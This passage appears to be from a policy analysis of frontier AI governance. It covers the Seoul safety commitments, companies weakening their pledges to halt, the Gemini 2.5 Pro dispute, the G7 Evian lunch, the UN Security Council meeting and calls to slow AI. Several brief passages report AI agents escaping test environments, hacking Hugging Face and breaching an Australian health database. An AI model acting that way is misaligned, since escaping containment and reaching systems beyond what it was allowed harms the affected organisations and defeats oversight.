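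All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause. The Seoul text required thresholds that someone could check, and most companies did not supply them. The study measured only what companies wrote, so a company with careful engineers but a vague policy would score badly.

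The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers a wider range of conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Seoul signatory | Own framework published | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
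|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

The small differences in this table probably mean little, because so much was left to each expert's judgement. Z.ai's position is more informative, because it has no framework but is only one step below xAI, which has one. Reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a dedicated safety team and signing general commitments. They described xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release.

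Mistral disputes the whole approach, and told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable answer to some of the indicators, but a weak excuse for having no framework. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a decision not to release matters more for Mistral than for a company that can switch its model off.

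### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over the commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025, the company released its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American testing institutes had examined the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a six-page card appeared three weeks after the release and a longer report followed in late June.

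On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians (later 63, including members of the devolved legislatures). PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, especially paragraph VIII. It asks Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each model which outside bodies tested it and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had checked Gemini 2.5 for safety. It also told Time that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

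Whether Google broke its commitments depends on which commitment is considered. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside results only "as appropriate", so giving the institute late access was not clearly a breach. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing a report on a particular model. Google had called the release a preview. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument that it was a deployment, since anyone could use the model, but the commitments do not define deployment and there is no agreed definition to settle the question.

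The complaint is strongest on paragraph VIII, in which Google promised to explain how governments were involved in its assessments. Journalists asked about this in April, and Google did not tell them. By the end of August it had named the AI Security Institute. A promise of transparency achieves little if the explanation comes five months after the release, though Google can say that it did eventually explain.

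Nobody had the authority to decide the matter. The British government was the obvious judge because it had obtained the promise and ran the testing institute. When an MP asked in July 2025 for its assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She did not say whether Google had complied. A government that depends on a company's goodwill for early access to its models has a reason not to accuse it of bad faith.

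Nolan notes that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI had stronger models at the time, so its position was defensible. But OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 met that definition, and therefore whether the commitments applied.

### How the promise to halt changed

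Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pause did not depend on competitors stopping too, but the first version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. Under the policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

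Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute's index, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic would now consider such a pause only if its competitors did the same. The new version replaced the old trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

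Anthropic publicly explained the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

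The argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops, its customers and perhaps its researchers move to less careful ones, which build the dangerous model anyway. But this was equally true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise despite already having well-funded competitors. The main change since then was in how much the company would lose by pausing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for dropping the promise openly, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. That seems right, though it does little to help a government that had been relying on the promise.

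OpenAI had made a narrower change in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already pose. It may do so only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. The framework still provides for halting development at its highest capability level.

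OpenAI's conditions are real limits, but the second becomes easier to meet as competitors' safeguards weaken. If a competitor releases a weakly filtered model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little to the total risk. OpenAI could then release its own with fewer safeguards and still argue that overall risk had not increased. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

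According to Nong, Google DeepMind and Meta went further and "voided those commitments entirely". The index is slightly milder about Meta, with one reviewer saying only that it had backslid. In its earlier framework, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, which was one of the plainest promises in the industry. The current Meta and Google frameworks both date from April 2026, within eight weeks of Anthropic's change. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry, but the dates alone cannot show that Google and Meta were following its lead.

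These four are among the six companies whose policies had covered both parts of the Seoul commitment. The index does not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Because of the revision clause, weakening the promise to halt does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its change and gave reasons, as the text requires for every revision. The clearer breaches are less dramatic changes made without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened in this way, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell honest adaptation from backsliding when a company publishes no record of its changes.

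### Whether a company can bind itself

A promise to halt costs a company nothing until a model reaches the threshold. Keeping it may then be extremely expensive, and the people who would bear the cost are free to rewrite the promise. Semafor's account of the 2026 change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, quotes a board member who wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The comparison fits the old policy badly, because Anthropic could change that policy at any time.

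In an invented example, a six-month halt would cost a leading company $20 billion if its rivals carried on, but only $3 billion if they stopped too. Breaking its promise to halt would cost it $8 billion in lost customers, staff and trust. The company would therefore keep the promise only if its rivals stopped. It might do better still by revising the promise a few months early, when it would lose less trust. An unconditional promise would be believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded $20 billion and the company could not avoid that penalty by revising the promise.

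A company's promise to stop only if its rivals stop is more believable than an unconditional one, since the company would probably keep it. But if every company makes this promise, each waits for the others and nobody stops, even when all of them would accept a joint halt. The companies also need a way to verify that the others have stopped. No company can provide this alone, and competitors have little reason to trust one another's word. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

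This conclusion is less bleak for a restraint agreement than for pledges. A company that says it would pause if its rivals did has told its government that it could accept verified restraint on all sides. In the earlier example of two governments bargaining over a delay, the fifth company refused a delay of more than two months because it expected others to cheat. An agreement with inspectors would meet the condition that Anthropic now attaches to a pause. The government should still treat such statements with caution, because a company risks little by making them while no agreement is on offer.

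Companies can make firmer commitments on smaller matters, such as appointing outside reviewers, publishing reports on fixed dates, and giving a named officer the power to stop a release. Outsiders can see at once if a report is missing or a reviewer has resigned. Anthropic's new policy moves in this direction, and the company may have replaced a large promise it would not have kept with several modest ones that it will. The Future of Life Institute found much less of this at other companies. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

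### Paris and New Delhi

Later summits did not fix the weaknesses of the Seoul text. The Paris summit in February 2025 was the deadline for the frameworks, and the hosts could have used it to examine them and ask for more. Instead, the summit focused on investment and public-interest AI, and companies made no new joint promise to halt. At the New Delhi summit a year later, companies promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful, but they do not restrain any company. Within days of that summit, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

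The companies were willing to sign something at each of these meetings, and the content followed the host's interests. Britain and South Korea sought and got promises about extreme risks, while India wanted evidence about jobs and better coverage of its languages. This suggests that governments could have asked for more in Paris, although by then several companies had still not done what they had already promised.

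### Preparing for law or replacing it

One advantage of the Seoul approach was its speed. Six months after Bletchley, companies from six countries had agreed to one text, while states took about two years to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Several people who welcomed the commitments in 2024 also expected law to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

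Some legislation followed the commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds and safeguards, and New York's RAISE Act has similar provisions. The EU's code of practice also calls for a framework from its signatories. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three regimes. Legislators had a dozen existing documents showing what such a policy might contain, and companies that had already written one would have struggled to argue that it couldn't be done.

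Seoul's contribution to this is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the summit, and EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the commitments were announced. Legislators might well have copied Anthropic's policy without the summit. The summit probably helped by spreading the practice of publishing frameworks to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and G42, and by giving it a common vocabulary.

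The hosts got agreement quickly because the terms let each company set its own thresholds, judge its own compliance and change its mind. If they had insisted on a common threshold or an outside judge, the talks would surely have taken longer and some companies would have stayed away. Seoul shows that governments can collect signatures on a pledge quickly, but it is weak evidence of how long the same companies would take to accept binding duties as parties to a treaty.

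The evidence that pledges displaced binding rules is strongest in Britain. In 2024, Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A year later, when an MP asked about Google, the government was still relying on signatories to keep their word. The pledges gave ministers something to cite when asked what they were doing about extreme risks. Britain might not have legislated even without the pledges, since it had other reasons to hesitate, including competition for investment.

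California law turned the companies' promise to publish a framework into a legal duty. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Each company still chooses what its framework says, so a company that fears a fine has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework for its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy, which probably makes the voluntary policy easier to revise.

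Publication and reporting have moved from pledge into law, while the promise to halt has mostly weakened. Mistral will be an early test of whether law secures publication and reporting better than the pledge did. It ignored the Seoul deadline but has signed the EU's code, which requires it to supply a framework to regulators.

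## Chief executives at the G7 and the UN Security Council in 2026

In 2026 the chief executives of companies that had made promises to governments at Seoul began making requests of governments. They did so only as advisers, at the June summit of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, and at the UN Security Council in September.

### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders and several guest governments held a working lunch with about a dozen AI executives. The Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral among them. Semafor reported that Altman sat between President Trump and the Egyptian president and was the first executive to speak. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative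 AI Governance* (2026) notes that G7 leaders had held a formal session with business only once before, when internet executives came to Deauville in 2011.

The lunch took place amid a dispute about access to advanced AI. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and the company took both offline. The shutdown was worldwide and came without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). President Macron said he had forcefully urged Trump not to reserve the most advanced AI for the United States, Newsday (2026) reported.

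Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations somewhere to cooperate. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The Policy Center for the New South says Amodei and Hassabis reportedly favoured tighter export controls on China, and it presents Altman's plan as the more open one. The difference may be smaller than that, because Altman's colleague Chris Lehane described the forum to reporters as a space for "the different democratic countries", and Semafor reported that the United States might lead it.

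None of these proposals would have directly limited what a company may build. Lehane hoped that common standards would help secure continued access to frontier models. After 12 June, access was a commercial concern as well as a diplomatic one, because a company that can suddenly lose its foreign customers has good reason to want an agreed test it can pass.

Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform for democracies to set common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The leaders put little of this in writing, and none of their nine statements, on subjects from geopolitics to cancer, was devoted to frontier AI. However, Bitter quotes agreed wording on "impartial evaluations" of AI models and mentions reports of an American-led programme for "trusted partners". A fuller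 text would have been useful because G7 members have a decent record of keeping written promises. Kirton puts their compliance with earlier AI and quantum commitments at 74%.

The lunch created no formal institution, and it is unclear whether the September meeting took place or what it produced. Altman was still asking for common standards at the UN that month, and Britain's foreign secretary described a single global set of standards as a goal for 2027. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said of Evian that "the consensus was we need something". Governments and companies could agree on that because nobody had yet settled who would lead the forum or whether its standards would be binding.

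### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Members had recent incidents to discuss. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

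Four people briefed the Council. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Altman followed. Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, joined by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their requests.

| Speaker | What states should set up | What companies should do |
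|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats | Build no system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess models and verify commitments; common tests and notice of serious incidents | Slow down as much as each release requires |
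| Delangue (Hugging Face) | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; wider use of open-source tools | Share full records of what their agents did, under a legal duty |

Amodei's request for verification comes closest to what a restraint agreement would need. He and Altman also said their companies would slow the release of models if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. These releases do not break the promise, because each company decides for itself whether a threat exists, as under the Seoul commitments.

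The Council heard from no Chinese company. Reuters had reported before the meeting that DeepSeek was due to take part (Stanciuc, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, 2026), and Zhang wrote that both DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak (*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, 2026). But a French official's list of speakers the day before had only the four names above (The Brussels Times, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026), and 尚 and 谭 named the same four after the meeting (*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

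It is unclear why the Chinese companies were absent. Beijing may have preferred its ambassador to speak for the country. That would fit an episode in July, when Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. Observers quoted in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) saw the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. All three companies that advised the Council were American. If only US companies took part in negotiations over restraint, China would be dealing with them as well as a US delegation, and might well refuse to let the companies stay.

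### How governments answered

The United States rejected the executives' main request. The day before the Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. Kratsios also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States was, however, willing to make a narrow deal on AI incidents directly with China.

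China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" and called on countries to promote open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. The forum that executives discussed at Evian, a US-led club of democracies, is roughly what Fu warned against.

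Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, wanted humans to keep control of AI but worried about exclusion from the technology. He supported a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must not become "another facet of ongoing arms race". A country in Pakistan's position can find it hard to distinguish a rule that slows the leading companies from one that keeps their products at home.

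Russia's delegate made the only objection that bears directly on the companies' role. 尚 and 谭 report that he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any international dialogue to be between governments. That would rule out companies as parties, though perhaps not as invited speakers.

These answers are a fair test of an idea from two-level bargaining, that companies which want more restraint than their government can change the outcome only if they persuade its leader or create consequences for refusing. Before Evian, Kirton had expected the executives to tell Trump that the United States could not secure its own networks without help from its allies. By September the heads of two leading American companies were publicly asking for international standards, with British and French support, and the US position had not changed. This doesn't show that company support is useless,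 because Altman and Amodei attached no consequences to a refusal and kept releasing models while they waited.

### The Manchester Compact

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the executives the warmest reception. He told the Council that they were right when they said "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China.

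On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Burnham addressed the proposal to nations, and companies would be involved mainly by making the disclosures and submitting to the checks.

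The companies' legal position would depend on what governments did next. They would be regulated if G20 members wrote the Compact into national law, but if members stopped at a declaration, the companies could at most make another pledge. Britain may be slow to legislate. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. If other governments take the same view, companies will face no new duties until the G20 agrees. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there as easily as in the Security Council.

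The G20 at least brings the United States and China into the same negotiation, which the G7 platform would not have done, but it does not include Pakistan.

### The argument for giving companies a seat

In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman argued that companies should attend AI summits and sign any resulting agreements, but without the rights of states and with governments keeping the final say. Suleyman ran an AI company, Inflection, at the time.

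1. A few companies control the most capable AI systems.
2. These companies know things about the systems that governments do not.
3. Rules that governments write without the companies will therefore fail.
4. So the companies should have a seat.

Brookings defends a more guarded version. It describes the executives at Evian as "sovereigns of intelligence" sitting beside "sovereigns of geography", and advises the G7 to accept their offer of common standards on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part in writing the standards, and the result must be enforceable. (Google and Meta give money to Brookings, as its article discloses.)

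The word "seat" is ambiguous because a company with a seat could be either an adviser or a party. Much of the disagreement comes from people citing evidence that companies are useful advisers to argue that they should be parties.

### Control and knowledge

Anthropic's experience in June weakens the claim about control. The company did not think the security concern justified the government's order, but complied. A supporter of company seats can rightly answer that only Washington had this power, while Macron could only ask. But a seat for Anthropic would not have helped him, because the company could not have promised France access in defiance of its own government.

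A company can usually keep a promise of restraint on its own, because it can do less than its government allows, though not more. Its signature matters most when it is more willing to accept limits than its government is, as Altman and Amodei said they were in September. This seems the best reason for making companies parties to an agreement. That reason holds only if a company would accept a binding duty while its rivals stayed free, and the companies' retreat from their pledges to halt suggests that few would.

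The claim about knowledge is easier to accept. Kirton observes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and that Anthropic's Mythos model shocked all of them by exposing how vulnerable their computer systems were. But governments can get much of this information through reporting rules, tests and whistleblower protection, without offering companies a seat. The UN's scientific panel has published a detailed account of the July escape, so executives are not the only people who can brief diplomats.

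Compulsion has limits too. Officials can demand a test result only if they know that someone ran the test, and a company that resents a request can answer it narrowly. A cooperative adviser may volunteer a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. Jurisdiction also matters, since the United States can compel OpenAI far more easily than Australia or Pakistan can.

The Australian case suggests that goodwill does not solve this problem. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June and says the government learned of it only in September. Altman also addressed the G7 in June. OpenAI may have needed some of the time before September to discover what its agent had done, but its role as an adviser to governments did not ensure that Australia heard quickly. A duty to report incidents to every affected state within days would help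 Australia more than another speech. An agreement could impose that duty on companies directly or through their home governments.

### Whether rules fail without the companies

Rules can fail because they are unworkable or because the people they bind ignore them. Companies can warn of unworkable rules as advisers, without signing the agreement. Inspectors and penalties are still needed to deal with violations, even though signing may make a company somewhat more likely to comply.

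Most of the precedents that people mentioned around the Evian summit came from finance. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body he once chaired. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both are encouraging because their standards changed behaviour. Countries that ignore the task force risk being blacklisted, which damages them in financial markets, and national regulators enforce Basel III.

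However, the members of these bodies are governments, central banks and regulators, not banks, which comment on drafts. The examples therefore support common standards with strong enforcement but, if anything, count against company membership. The best reply is that bank supervisors had long experience and their own experts before they wrote such rules, whereas public testing of frontier AI is only a few years old and depends on the companies for access. That might justify giving companies a larger advisory role now and reducing it as governments learn.

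### Status without accountability

The Policy Center for the New South describes the executives at Evian as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders". Voters can remove Carney or Macron but not Altman, who owes duties to his company and not to the public of any country. Altman made a similar point when he told the UN Security Council that governments "accountable to the people they serve" must shape the most important decisions.

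A seat at these meetings can help a company even if it changes no policy. A photograph with heads of government makes the company look responsible to customers and investors, and a minister who has just praised a chief executive's candour may find it awkward to fine the company a month later. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in November that the companies themselves must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported him as saying that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because states held their makers to account.

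Bremmer and Suleyman answer this objection well by arguing that companies should be bound by the rules they help to write. An adviser gains status without taking on any obligations, so the objection applies more strongly to the meetings in Evian and New York than to a treaty with companies as parties. It would still apply to the treaty, because a company would answer to a tribunal and the other signatories, but the public would have no say in choosing the company.

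### Rivals and open models

Advisers can also shape rules to disadvantage their competitors. Suppose, hypothetically, that every new frontier model needed an outside evaluation costing $30 million. That would be 0.3% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 15% of the budget of a new developer with $200 million. The established company could sincerely recommend the rule on safety grounds and also benefit from having fewer rivals.

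Open models are an even harder case, because a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would in effect ban open models at the frontier. It would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their best models on servers they control, and it might force Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot out of the frontier market. It could still be right, because the danger may be real even if some companies benefit from the rule. But negotiators who heard only from companies with closed models would probably underestimate the harm to everyone else.

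Delangue presented the opposing view to the Council. He warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies and everyone else, and argued for open-source tools to spread control more widely. He has interests too, because his company hosts open models, and each adviser recommended rules that their own company could accept. Delangue's proposal that companies share full records of their agents' actions would presumably be hardest on those that now keep such records secret.

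Inviting companies with opposed interests is thus a partial remedy, and both forums did this to some extent, the G7 by including smaller developers and the Council by including Delangue. It works less well where the companies agree. Brookings warns that all of them would probably prefer standards confined to technical questions, which would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Civil society groups and independent scientists have more reason to object to that than a rival developer does. If an industry's interests conflict with the whole purpose of a treaty, states may do better to exclude it, as they did with tobacco companies.

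### Smaller states

The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Most of the countries that raised AI in 2026 have no frontier company, so giving companies seats would increase the influence of countries that already have the most.

In a hypothetical treaty body of 30 states with one vote each, the United States and Pakistan would each have 3.3% of the votes. Suppose ten companies, six of them American, also had one vote each. If those six sided with Washington, the American bloc would have 7 of the 40 votes, or 17.5%, while Pakistan's share would fall to 2.5%. American companies do not always side with Washington, as Anthropic's dispute in June shows, but they often would on questions such as export markets.

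Supporters of company seats can reply that companies need not have votes. Bremmer and Suleyman leave the final decision to states, and a treaty could bind companies and let them speak while leaving amendments to governments. Smaller states might even gain, because they could bring a complaint against OpenAI directly without first persuading Washington to act. But a company that signed would be accepting duties that governments could change without its consent, so they would have to offer it something valuable in return, such as secure access to foreign markets. Only states with large markets or control over chips can make that offer, and they would expect a larger say in the terms.

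## Company calls for a slowdown and the US–China talks of 2026

Six weeks after the lunch at Evian, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI research down, which their chief executives had not requested at the lunch. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI joined the call in September. The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea and agreed on a much smaller measure.

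### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it with his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

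The signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI models do much of the work of building their successors. They argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools exist for slowing down together. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for future use and were not asking anyone to change pace yet. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagreed among themselves, which may explain why the text is short.

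IFP, a think tank in Washington, breaks the letter's reasoning into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim, citing leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation by 2028 and a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. The other two claims rest more on qualitative argument, though IFP considers the risks serious enough to justify preparation.

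IFP also complains that "pacing" is vague, and offers a definition. Under it, a government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or applications of existing models. Under this scheme, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. An executive who endorses "pacing" might therefore mean anything from this to a strict speed limit.

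The US government was already restricting some AI models when the letter appeared. Officials took Anthropic's newest models offline in June, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune (2026) described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They limited who could use a finished model, but did not stop a company from using an unreleased model internally to build the next one, which was the signatories' main worry.

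### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown a kind of misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

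His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
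3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and to use it to study and correct how they behave. He did not propose to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

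The second step probably cannot deliver that much time by itself. Finke estimates that the American lead over China is around seven months. If American companies reached a dangerous capability a year later than planned and Chinese companies kept to their own schedule, the Chinese companies would reach it about five months before the American ones. They might catch up more slowly than this, because they learn partly from the outputs of American models. But a delay of one or two years seems to require the third step or a much longer lead. Amodei also wants a longer lead, and he repeated that month that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, which made the third step harder to negotiate.

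### Who agreed and who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said, the day after the letter appeared, that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown, and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. IFP lists Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, among those who have said they would support managing the pace of AI development.

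The state politicians who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI also gave their support. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) released on 4 September, they called on the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was speaking on stage, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an interview with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as evidence that the industry was not united behind Altman and Amodei. Meta was also divided internally, since some of its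 employees were among the July signatories.

### The answers from Washington and Beijing

Both governments replied on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail his country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI.

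Analysts whom Forlini interviewed thought neither leader was close to planning a slowdown. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the balance of technological power and would not wait for American permission to speed up or slow down. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA believed Xi did want a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models. But the two countries had not yet agreed on basic matters, such as the role of government and which models to test.

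### From New York to Shenzhen

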